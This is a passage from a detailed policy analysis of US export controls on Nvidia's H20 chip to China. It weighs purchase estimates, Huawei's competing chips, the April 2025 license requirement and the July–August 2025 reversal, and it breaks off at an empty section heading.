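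Gupta and colleagues also looked for evidence in the code. It uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a networking feature that Nvidia limits to data center chips. All of this fits the H20 and the A100, H100 and H800 equally well, and the researchers acknowledge that the code alone isn't enough to distinguish between these generations. They also put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, although it has only 15 percent of the H100's computing speed.

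The Institute for Progress (IFP) used the same claim in April 2025 to argue that Tencent had probably built a cluster large enough to break the supercomputer end-use rule. IFP noted that the README covers only fine-tuning, but added that an independent analysis had confirmed the use of H20s. That analysis is probably the one by Gupta and colleagues, which relies on the same README and so would add little independent confirmation.

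Tencent could have pre-trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. IFP gives the model's total training compute as 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, either 10,000 H20s or 1,500 H800s would have taken about 68 days. At the price ratio above, the H20s would have cost 2.3 times as much, but a company that couldn't get enough H800s might still have paid that. Tencent fine-tuned the model on H20s, but whether it also used them for pre-training is unknown.

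### How many H20s did China buy?

The usual estimate is that about one million H20s went to China in 2024. It comes from SemiAnalysis, which, according to Somala, estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s that year and that most of them probably went to China. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an article by Blablová and Rahman (2025) for the research group Epoch AI, similarly puts legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 at roughly one million, mostly H800s and H20s. H20s should account for most of these, since the H800 had needed a license since October 2023. The two figures may well come from the same estimate.

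The Information reported in early April 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP divided this by an average price of roughly $12,000 to get 1.33 million chips. At $10,000 per chip, the estimate would be 1.6 million, and at $14,000, about 1.1 million. These figures count orders rather than deliveries, and the license requirement froze the orders within days of the report.

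IFP describes the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips at the time. That is correct for the number of chips, but Colossus uses H100s, which are faster than H20s. The 1.33 million H20s in the order had almost exactly the same total computing speed as Colossus and eight times its memory bandwidth.

### The H20's share of China's computing power

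The same thing happens in estimates of the H20's share of the national total. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, sells the Ascend series. Blablová and Rahman list the Ascend 910B at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the newer 910C at 752 trillion operations per second with 3.2 terabytes per second. Both have much more computing speed than the H20 but less bandwidth.

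Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024. Together they could perform 75 quintillion (75 × 10¹⁸) operations per second, compared with 148 quintillion for a million H20s, so the H20s made up 66 percent of the combined computing speed. They made up 93 percent of the combined memory bandwidth, with 4.0 million terabytes per second compared with 0.32 million for the Huawei chips.

The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. Blablová and Rahman write that smugglers probably also brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips, so one row adds 50,000 H100s. The 2025 rows show what would have happened if Nvidia had delivered the whole order, using the lowest and highest of the main public estimates for Huawei.

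| New chips counted | H20 share of computing speed | H20 share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: 1 million H20s and 200,000 910Bs | 66% | 93% |
| 2024: the same, plus 50,000 smuggled H100s | 54% | 89% |
| 2025: 1.33 million H20s and 200,000 910Cs | 57% | 89% |
| 2025: 1.33 million H20s and 400,000 910Cs | 40% | 81% |

These are shares of the chips added in a year, not of all the chips China owned. Chinese companies had stockpiled A100s, A800s and H800s before the controls took effect, and no good count of those exists. Including them would lower the H20's share of computing speed much more than its share of bandwidth. About 150,000 H800s match the computing speed of a million H20s, but matching their bandwidth takes 1.2 million. The calculation also leaves out AMD and the smaller Chinese chipmakers.

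Peak speed probably understates the H20's contribution, because the chip uses a larger fraction of its peak than an H800 does, but bandwidth overstates it for any company that serves large batches. The lower column of shares is more relevant to concerns about Chinese pre-training, and the higher column to concerns about long reasoning and reinforcement learning, so no single "share of China's AI compute" is suitable for both.

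The chip appears to have remained useful after sales stopped. vLLM's *Hy3 preview*, a guide to running a newer Tencent model, lists the 141-gigabyte H20-3e first among the chips that can serve the model on a single eight-chip server. Eight 80-gigabyte H100s don't have enough memory to hold the model at 16-bit precision.

### The case for selling

Supporters of H20 sales argued that Huawei would supply Chinese developers if Nvidia did not, and that selling the chip keeps those developers on American software. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that China had made "enormous progress" and was "right behind us", as Blablová and Rahman report. He lobbied President Trump in person, warning that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion and that the US needed to keep exporting chips to maintain its lead in AI. White House AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended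 the sales on similar grounds.

Huang has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. The stronger part of it is about software. Developers program Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a platform that has been documented and refined for more than fifteen years, has many users and works closely with the programs in which developers write their models. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019. Developers often complain that it is unstable and poorly documented, and that their programs crash on it.

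Part of CUDA's advantage comes from its many users, who find faults, write missing tools and train new engineers. Few Chinese companies have a reason to do this work for Huawei while they can buy Nvidia chips. If sales are blocked, some of the best AI engineers in the world will have to make Huawei's CANN software usable, and their improvements will remain even if the US later allows sales again. The money Chinese companies would have spent on H20s could also pay for Huawei's next chip.

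Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help convert their CUDA code. In January 2024, iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and it released the first such reasoning model a year later. iFlytek is under US sanctions, so it had a stronger reason than most developers to give up on Nvidia.

Huang also said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to 50 percent, from about 90 percent before the controls. That is hard to reconcile with estimates that Nvidia delivered about five times as many chips in 2024 as Huawei made. He may have counted differently or included the effect of the April license requirement.

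### The case against selling

Opponents reply that Huawei can't make enough chips, whatever the demand. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, collects estimates for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected Huawei to make 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

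Some of the dies in Huawei's chips were left over from earlier production by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, which reached Huawei in violation of US rules. McGuire suspects that most or all of the 910Bs and 910Cs used these dies. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC can't buy the most advanced equipment, and Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of its dies at this level of technology work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

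Huawei had also stockpiled memory. News of the planned HBM controls leaked almost six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to buy more than a year's supply. IFP calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's stocks of components might be enough for around a million 910Cs. Once those ran out, Huawei would have to depend on what China could make.

The 1.33 million H20s on order, at 96 gigabytes each, would have brought China about 128 million gigabytes of scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as much as a million of Huawei's 910Cs contain. The memory is permanently attached, so Huawei couldn't have reused it in its own chips, but Chinese AI companies could still have used it in the H20s. IFP therefore proposed controlling any data center chip packaged with a type of HBM the US already restricts, or else adding a memory bandwidth limit to the chip controls.

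IFP also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, and that each H20 took up manufacturing capacity that could have gone to an H100 or a newer chip for an American buyer. This is a good argument against producing more H20s. It applies less to those Nvidia had already built, which it had designed for China and could not easily sell elsewhere.

Beijing has supported domestic chips with subsidies and pressure on buyers since long before the H20. If the government guarantees Huawei customers, American sales can't take them away. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for at least the next few years. They found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese companies could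 legally buy suitable Nvidia chips for most of those years.

### Could Huawei have replaced the H20?

McGuire mainly compares Huawei with Nvidia as a whole. Even if Huawei had made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest production figure he cites, it would have produced only about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. This is a good answer to the claim that Huawei is about to overtake Nvidia. But Huawei would need much less computing power to replace the H20 in China, because the H20 was a small part of Nvidia's output when measured by computing speed.

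The table compares possible Huawei output with the 1.33 million H20s that the three Chinese companies ordered. A value of 1 means Huawei's chips would match the whole order. The Commerce Department's estimate does not specify the type of chip, so the table treats every chip in it as a 910C.

| Huawei chips | Computing speed, relative to the order | Memory bandwidth, relative to the order |
|---|---|---|
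| 200,000 910Cs (Commerce Department estimate for 2025) | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs (Huawei's 2025 plan, according to Somala) | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 400,000 910Cs (top of the range in McGuire) | 1.52 | 0.24 |
| 1 million 910Cs (IFP's estimate of what the stockpiles allowed) | 3.81 | 0.60 |

Huawei's 2025 output was about equal to the H20 order in total computing speed, and perhaps 50% larger, but it had at most a quarter of the order's total memory bandwidth. Computing speed, the measure the US rules use, therefore supports the case for H20 sales, while memory bandwidth supports the case against them.

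DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C reached about 60 percent of the H100's performance at inference. IFP concluded from this that the 910C was well behind the H20, because it believed the H20 was faster than the H100. But in large-scale decode, the H20 reached only about 26 percent of the H100's speed. At 60 percent, one 910C would match about 2.3 H20s, and 200,000 to 400,000 910Cs would match 460,000 to 920,000 H20s. This conversion is rough because the tests had different setups, and Huawei's less reliable software would probably reduce the numbers. Still, the 910C is a serious alternative to the H20 for a company that can get it.

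Most companies could not buy as many of Huawei's Ascend chips as they wanted, so opponents of H20 sales have the stronger argument here. If Huawei was already selling every chip it could make, blocking the H20 took H20s away from China in 2025 without adding any Ascends. US regulations contain a similar test, called foreign availability, under which a control may be ineffective if a non-US source offers something of comparable quality "in sufficient quantities". IFP concluded that Huawei failed on quantity, and the production estimates support that conclusion even if IFP's comparison of quality was too unfavorable to the 910C.

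The effect over several years is less certain. Supporters of sales can argue that a shortage raises Huawei's prices, attracts investment and gets engineers used to its software. But the H20 competes with Huawei mainly in inference, the work that Chinese companies were most willing to move off Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent have said that they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, and Huawei is also concentrating on inference. H20 sales might take some of that business from Huawei, but they would do less to keep Chinese developers on CUDA for training, where it matters most to them.

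In December 2025, McGuire projected that Huawei would make about a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half from the new 950 series. This assumes that Huawei more than doubles its output after the stockpiled memory begins to run out. The 910Cs alone would have 1.9 times the combined computing speed of the 2025 H20 order and 30 percent of its combined bandwidth. Other Chinese companies would add to this supply. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, the best of which has about 80 percent of the A100's performance.

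McGuire also points out that the 950 chips have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C, and suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make powerful chips in China. That is plausible, but a company focused on inference might also choose to give up some computing speed. Nvidia gave up much more with the H20, and Chinese companies still wanted the chip. On Huawei's roadmap, none of its chips exceeds the H200 in either speed or bandwidth until late 2027.

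Opponents of the sales disagree about Beijing's intentions. If Beijing always favors domestic chips, selling the H20 can't create much dependence. But McGuire thinks the Chinese government's later refusal to let in the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, because the country needed all the computing power it could get. In December 2025, DeepSeek still described a lack of computing power as its biggest constraint. If McGuire is right, Chinese companies would buy Nvidia chips again as soon as Beijing let them. The demand that the dependence argument relies on would then be real, but the Chinese government would decide how long it lasted.

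## Why did the US require a license in April 2025?

The main reason was alarm over DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025 and made inference chips look more important. The narrower official reason was that H20s might end up in a supercomputer in China. This let BIS apply an existing rule by letter instead of writing a new one.

### From DeepSeek to Mar-a-Lago

Many in the Biden administration had already favored restricting the H20, according to Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND. He said on *EMERGENCY POD*, an episode of the China and technology podcast ChinaTalk, that they had to deal with many stakeholders and differing opinions, and ran out of time.

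R1 revived the idea of restricting the H20. Soon after its release, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, asking him to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to restrict chips that the rules did not cover, such as the H20. The Diplomat's *The US Flip-flop Over H20 Chip Restrictions* (2025) reports that news of early talks about the H20 within Trump's team came out the same day. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the chip.

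Somala, who had worked for the same House committee, published *Ban the H20* in ChinaTalk's newsletter in March. Besides its case about inference, the essay argues that if the US waited until inference dominated AI development, Chinese companies would already have the hardware. Export controls usually take one to two years to have their full effect because buyers keep using the chips they already own. The delay is longer for inference chips because they stay useful for longer than training chips.

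Chinese companies were buying the H20 in large numbers. Tencent alone ordered 100,000 to 200,000, according to ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, and by early April Chinese orders for the year had reached $16 billion. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported for NPR, in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, that the buyers were stockpiling because they expected US controls. The expected controls therefore brought forward some of the sales they were meant to prevent.

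On Friday, April 4, Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Five days later, Feng and Allyn reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the White House had put its planned controls on the H20 on hold after the dinner. The sources said the controls had been in preparation for months and could have taken effect that week. One said the change came after Nvidia promised new investments in US data centers. Feng and Allyn could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner.

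On April 9, the day the NPR report appeared, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license. Nvidia didn't disclose this until April 15, and until then outside analysts believed that the chip would not be restricted. On April 14, Hausenloy (2025) wrote in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* that the administration had seemed ready to block the sales until a few days before. The same day, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia announced plans to build AI servers worth up to $500 billion in the US over four years.

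The administration dismissed the NPR report as "fake news", according to The Diplomat. Huang may have won a real pause at the dinner that lasted less than a week, or the sources' information may already have been out of date. The second message, on April 14, suggests at least some indecision, since officials would have had less reason to send it if they had settled the duration on April 9.

### What the notice covered

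BIS did not publish the notice, but Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes its terms. Nvidia needed a license to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. The requirement also applied to companies headquartered in those countries or with an ultimate parent there, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having the chips delivered to a data center in Malaysia.

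Besides the H20, the notice covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". BIS now controlled both kinds of bandwidth, which the 2023 rule had not counted and which Nvidia had kept when it cut the chip's computing speed.

Intel gave its customers actual numbers, according to a Financial Times article summarized in Reuters' *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. A chip needed a license if it reached any of three limits:

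- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H20 has 4,000.
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth. The H20's links run at 900.
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two together. The H20 has about 4,900.

The H20 has almost three times the bandwidth allowed under the first and third limits, but its links alone would not have required a license. The memory limit is strict enough that an American company would have needed a license to sell China a chip that only matched the memory bandwidth of Huawei's older 910B, which is 1,600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's filing suggests a higher limit, equal to the H20's own bandwidth. Either BIS gave the two companies different terms or Nvidia summarized its own loosely.

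BIS apparently imposed the requirement, which also covered AMD's MI308 chip, through is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025). A paragraph of BIS's supercomputer end-use rule allows such letters. The firm thought BIS had probably chosen them to stop the stockpiling quickly while it worked on a new policy. A lack of staff may also have played a part, as Feng and Allyn reported that it had delayed the regulatory process at BIS, where several senior officials had left in February.

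Unlike the earlier chip limits, the bandwidth limits of April 2025 were never open to public comment. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that by July BIS had still not issued a rule to replace the letters. The lack of a rule made the requirement easier to relax when the administration changed its mind that month.

The official reason, the risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer, does not fit these criteria well. US rules define a supercomputer by its computing speed, which is the H20's weak point. According to a Reuters report republished by Fidelity, the chip's fast links to memory and to other chips could make it useful in a supercomputer. That is true, but if supercomputers had been the main worry, computing speed would have been the obvious thing to limit. More likely, officials were worried about inference and used the supercomputer rule because it was the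 quickest legal tool. Heim supports this explanation, recalling that the administration argued the chip was simply too good.

### Would the orders have filled supercomputers?

On April 15, IFP published a detailed argument that the H20 orders probably violated the supercomputer rule. The rule applies if three things are true:

- The chip is on a list of covered items. The H20 is, because the list includes chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second or have 150 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other chips.
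- It is going to a D:5 country. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all have their headquarters in China.
- The buyer will use it in a "supercomputer", which US rules define as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 double-precision or 200 single-precision petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet.

A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second, and single precision means 32-bit numbers. The first two conditions are straightforward, so the dispute is about the third.

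IFP put the H20's speed at 74 trillion operations per second (74 teraflops), so 2,703 chips would reach 200 petaflops. The reported orders came to about 1.33 million chips, and the three companies would have had to divide them among at least 494 clusters to stay below the limit. IFP thought this unlikely because large clusters are more efficient.

The figure of 74 teraflops is for TF32, an Nvidia format that takes in 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. In FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, the H20 reaches only 44 teraflops. IFP lists both speeds but does not explain why it uses the higher one. "Single-precision" normally refers to FP32, so 44 is the safer figure, although BIS could argue that TF32 counts because the definition refers to a system's "maximum theoretical" capacity. The choice changes the results considerably:

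| | At 74 teraflops (TF32) | At 44 teraflops (FP32) |
|---|---|---|
| H20s needed for 200 petaflops | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Clusters needed to keep 1.33 million H20s below the limit | 494 | 294 |
| Space taken up by a cluster at the limit | 15,300 cubic feet | 25,400 cubic feet |
| Time to train Hunyuan-Large just below the limit, at 40 percent of peak speed | 8.3 months | 5 months |

The space estimate is based on eight chips per server, four servers per rack, and two rows of racks with aisles. It is rough, but leaves plenty of margin at either speed. Taken literally, though, the definition has a loophole. An operator could connect any number of chips without ever having 200 petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet if it gave each chip 1.6 to 2.7 times as much space.

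The choice of format hardly matters for the order, which is so large that 294 separate clusters are not much more plausible than 494. It matters more for IFP's evidence about systems that already existed. IFP argued that Tencent had probably already built an H20 supercomputer, because training Hunyuan-Large below the limit would have taken four to nine months. But IFP's footnote gives 67 to 151 days, which fits about 4,545 chips, so IFP seems to have used the 44-teraflop figure in one place and the 74-teraflop figure in another. Five months is slow but not absurd for a company short of better chips. The argument also assumes that Tencent pre-trained the model on H20s, but Tencent's published guide mentions them only for fine-tuning and serving.

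IFP wrote that the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model were also likely in breach. An H800 performs about 495 trillion operations per second in TF32, which puts the cluster at just over 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit. In FP32 it performs 67 trillion, which puts the cluster at 137 petaflops, within the limit.

IFP inferred that H20 clusters above the limit existed but did not identify one, and it acknowledged that Chinese companies might in theory have built none. Its reasoning about efficiency applies mainly to training, in which thousands of chips work on one job. The H20 is mostly used for inference, which does not need such large groups. Ant Group runs the decode stage of DeepSeek-R1 on groups of 16 H20s, and each group has about 1.2 petaflops even at the higher figure. The scattered, disconnected chips that the Alibaba Cloud researcher described would probably not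 count as supercomputers either.

Whether an H20 data center is a supercomputer depends on what counts as one "system". If a system is all the servers in a building that share a network, almost any large H20 data center qualifies in either format. If the chips have to work closely together, a data center full of H20s serving separate users might never qualify. A note to the definition describes a supercomputer as "typically" having thousands of "closely coupled" computing cores, which favors the narrower reading but doesn't require it.

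BIS could require a license by letter without settling any of this, because it only had to judge that the risk was too high. Without a letter, the rule applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which includes awareness that the use is highly probable. IFP argued that the size of the orders was a red flag that obliged Nvidia to investigate. Once BIS sent its letter, Nvidia needed a license whatever it knew about its customers. IFP later added a note to its paper saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule. That overstates the notice, since Nvidia mentioned only a risk in its filing.

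### Who pushed for the control?

IFP's paper recommended an is-informed letter based on the supercomputer rule. BIS had done almost exactly that six days earlier, so the paper cannot have prompted the decision. But it gave the press an explanation for a decision the government had barely explained, and Reuters quoted it on the day Nvidia disclosed the notice.

A proposal from IFP may have had some influence. On March 17, in response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, the institute recommended adding memory bandwidth to the measures used in chip controls. BIS used memory bandwidth in its notice about three weeks later. But officials had been discussing the H20 since January, and there is no direct evidence that they took the idea from IFP. Anyone who had read SemiAnalysis' November 2023 article could have reached the same conclusion.

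The wording of the notice is the best evidence that technical analysis mattered. Its drafters understood that the H20's value lay in its memory and its links, and they wrote the criteria to match, so that Nvidia could not sell a slightly different chip with the same bandwidth. But analysis alone had not been enough. The main facts about the chip had been public for 17 months before the government acted, and Nvidia sold about a million H20s in that time.

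It is not clear who inside the government pushed the decision through. Feng and Allyn did not name their sources, and the Commerce Department said only that it was acting on "the President's directive" to protect national and economic security. The Diplomat points to Landon Heid, a former adviser to the House Select Committee whom Trump had nominated to lead export administration at BIS. His nomination suggested that policy was getting stricter, but it does not show that he worked on the H20 decision.

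The control went ahead even though the White House had lost one of its senior technology officials and BIS had lost much of its experienced staff. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the Mar-a-Lago dinner that the White House had just fired David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security. He and others were fired after a meeting between Trump and the activist Laura Loomer, and nothing in the report connects the firings with chips.

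Trade bargaining is another possible motive. The US raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent on April 9, the day of the notice, and China had recently put export controls on seven rare earths. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). The two countries had held trade talks in those cities in May and June. But in June Bessent had denied to Congress that the resulting agreement was a "quid pro quo", and had cited the H20 control as proof that the administration was getting tougher on chips.

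Rhodium Group observes that officials did not describe the control as a bargaining tool until July, when they had to justify lifting it. That makes Bessent's account weak evidence of what they intended in April. The planning had also begun in January, before the April tariffs. The trade conflict more convincingly explains the timing of the control than the decision to impose it. If the White House had shelved the plan after the dinner, the escalation with China would have been a good reason to revive it.

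### What it cost Nvidia

Nvidia first estimated that the license requirement would lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, commitments to buy parts and related reserves. In May, it reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion with its first-quarter results. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia said that the H20 had no market outside China and that the government had given it no grace period to sell its inventory.

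The charge covers chips and parts that Nvidia had already made or ordered, and does not include lost sales. In the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the notice and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Without the notice, the H20 would have brought in about 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Nvidia expected to lose a further $8 billion in H20 sales in the following quarter, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025).

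Nvidia's sales before the notice and the two losses add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in reported Chinese orders. This may be partly a coincidence, because the $8 billion loss was a forecast, but it suggests that Nvidia had delivered less than a third of the orders before the notice. At IFP's figure of $12,000 per chip, the $10.5 billion in lost sales equals about 875,000 H20s, nearly as many as China received in 2024.

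## Why were sales allowed again in July and August 2025?

The president appears to have made the July decision himself, after Jensen Huang argued to him in person that selling the H20 would help the United States. A trade truce with China made this easier, and some officials later described the decision as part of the truce. The 15 percent payment seems to have been a later idea, so it explains the terms of the August licenses better than it explains the July decision. None of the officials who defended the sales showed that the technical analysis behind the April control was wrong.

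### From the rare-earth dispute to the first licenses

China dominates the supply of rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, cell phones, electric vehicles and weapons. Its April export controls threatened production lines around the world. US negotiators thought they had secured new shipments at the Geneva talks in May, but the dispute continued, and the US retaliated with export controls on chip design software. Before the two sides met again in London in June, Fortune (2025) reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted rare earths to flow "just as they did before the beginning of April".

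After the London talks, both governments began to lift restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Bloomberg in late June that once China delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025). The Commerce Department ended the software controls on July 2, S&P Global reported, but the H20 still needed a license that nobody expected BIS to grant.

Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10. Four days later, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it of licenses.

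No licenses came for more than three weeks. Huang, still waiting for the government to carry out the agreement, went to see Trump again, according to heise online's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China*, which cites the Financial Times. They met on Wednesday, August 6, as Reuters reported in Tuoi Tre News' *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China, official says*. BIS issued the first licenses that Friday. On Sunday, a US official confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip revenues to US*.

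At a press conference on August 11, Trump said he had told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", and had asked for 20 percent before Huang negotiated him down to 15, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). The next day, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the government might make similar arrangements with other companies and that the Commerce Department was still working out the details, according to The National (2025).

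Bargaining over money is one possible reason for the delay, and a backlog at BIS is another. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that BIS had lost many staff and that tens of thousands of license applications were waiting. But BIS issued the H20 licenses within two days of Huang's second visit, so the backlog can't have been the only obstacle.

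### Objections from Congress and former officials

Members of both parties objected within a day of Nvidia's announcement. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the decision would give adversaries "our most advanced technologies", which was an exaggeration. Senate Democrats, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, later protested in a letter, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025).

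John Moolenaar, the select committee's Republican chairman, wrote to Lutnick on July 18 to ask how many H20s the department expected to license, who would get them and what had changed since it restricted the chip (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He wanted a briefing by August 8. BIS issued the first licenses that day.

Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected mainly to the use of export controls in trade talks. In a July 27 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), they quoted the export control statute, under which controls serve national security and foreign policy. They argued that allies would doubt American sincerity the next time Washington asked them to adopt their own controls.

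The next day, 20 former officials and policy experts asked Lutnick to stop the sales. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, published their letter. The signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and David Feith, whom the White House had fired in April. They made four main arguments:

- The H20 is very good at inference, and Chinese developers would build their next generation of models on it.
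- Making H20s uses scarce components and packaging capacity that could go into chips for American buyers.
- China's military would use both the chips and the models that run on them, because Beijing routinely adapts civilian technology for military purposes.
- Giving way on the H20 would encourage China to ask for more, and would weaken export controls in general.

Huang had already answered the military argument by saying that China's armed forces would not rely on chips that Washington could cut off at any time. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan before leaving his post in August, told The Wire China that the military purpose of the controls was "a nice lie". He thought the Chinese military would get the AI it wanted with or without the H20, and that the controls were really about economic competition.

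Ball is probably right about small military projects, for which China could use Huawei's chips or smuggled ones. But this does not answer the signatories' first argument. The companies that had ordered more than a million H20s wanted them to serve large numbers of users, and they could not get that many chips elsewhere.

### Did anyone refute the technical case?

Officials began to describe the H20 differently in July. Defending the control on June 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that the H20 was "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025). A month later, he said Huawei already had "an equivalent chip". Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and White House AI adviser David Sacks called it a "deprecated chip", according to Lowe's *US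 Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). In August, Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had it under a different name.

Lutnick and Sacks compared the H20 with Nvidia's other chips. Moolenaar called this "the wrong comparison", because the controls are meant to limit what China can do, and that depends on what Chinese companies could buy instead. Both sides could be right, since the fourth-best chip in Nvidia's range may still be the best one Chinese companies can get in large numbers. The table compares the main claims with the specifications and test results from the earlier sections.

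| Claim | What it compares | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The H20 is Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip (Lutnick) | Nvidia's own range | Fair by computing speed, counting Nvidia's newer generation as one chip and then the H200 and H100. By memory bandwidth, the H20 is ahead of the H100. |
| It is "obsolete" (Trump) | Newer chips | It belongs to an older generation, but Chinese companies ordered $16 billion worth of it in early 2025. |
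| Huawei has an "equivalent chip" (Bessent) | One chip with another | The 910C has five times the H20's computing speed, 80 percent of its memory bandwidth and a third more memory. Huawei could not make enough of them. |
| It far surpasses what Chinese companies can make (Moolenaar) | Chinese supply | Right about quantity. Chip for chip, it leads the 910C in memory bandwidth, by 25 percent, but not in speed or memory size. |
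| It outperforms the H100 at inference (the 20 signatories) | The H100 | Up to 19 percent faster with small batches, but about a quarter as fast in large-scale decode. |

The critics made mistakes that the administration could have exploited. The signatories based their claim about the H100 on a single source, the April paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), and Tim Fist, who co-wrote that paper, also signed the letter. Moolenaar wrote that Tencent had "almost certainly" trained Hunyuan-Large on an H20 supercomputer, but Tencent's published guide does not support this. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that a million H20s could significantly narrow the US lead in AI, or even let China overtake the US (Malay Mail, 2025). But China had already received about a million in 2024, and a million H20s have the computing speed of only 150,000 H100s.

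Officials called the chip old instead of making these points. It is old, but that doesn't affect how useful it is in China. No official seems to have disputed its memory bandwidth or its value for inference.

Bessent came closest to a technical rebuttal. His comparison with Huawei is defensible for individual chips, and it even understates Huawei's computing speed, but it doesn't account for how many chips China could make. Lutnick had told lawmakers in June that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, far fewer than it needed. If all of them were 910Cs, their combined memory bandwidth would have been 12 percent of that of the H20s Chinese companies had on order. In August, Sacks criticized earlier rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's figure.

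Hassett said on July 30 that the decision had followed "very, very careful scrutiny of all the factors" (Pan 2025, *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*). The administration published no analysis with the decision. It may have had a better technical argument in private, but its public argument does not refute the main findings about the H20.

### Was it a concession in the trade talks?

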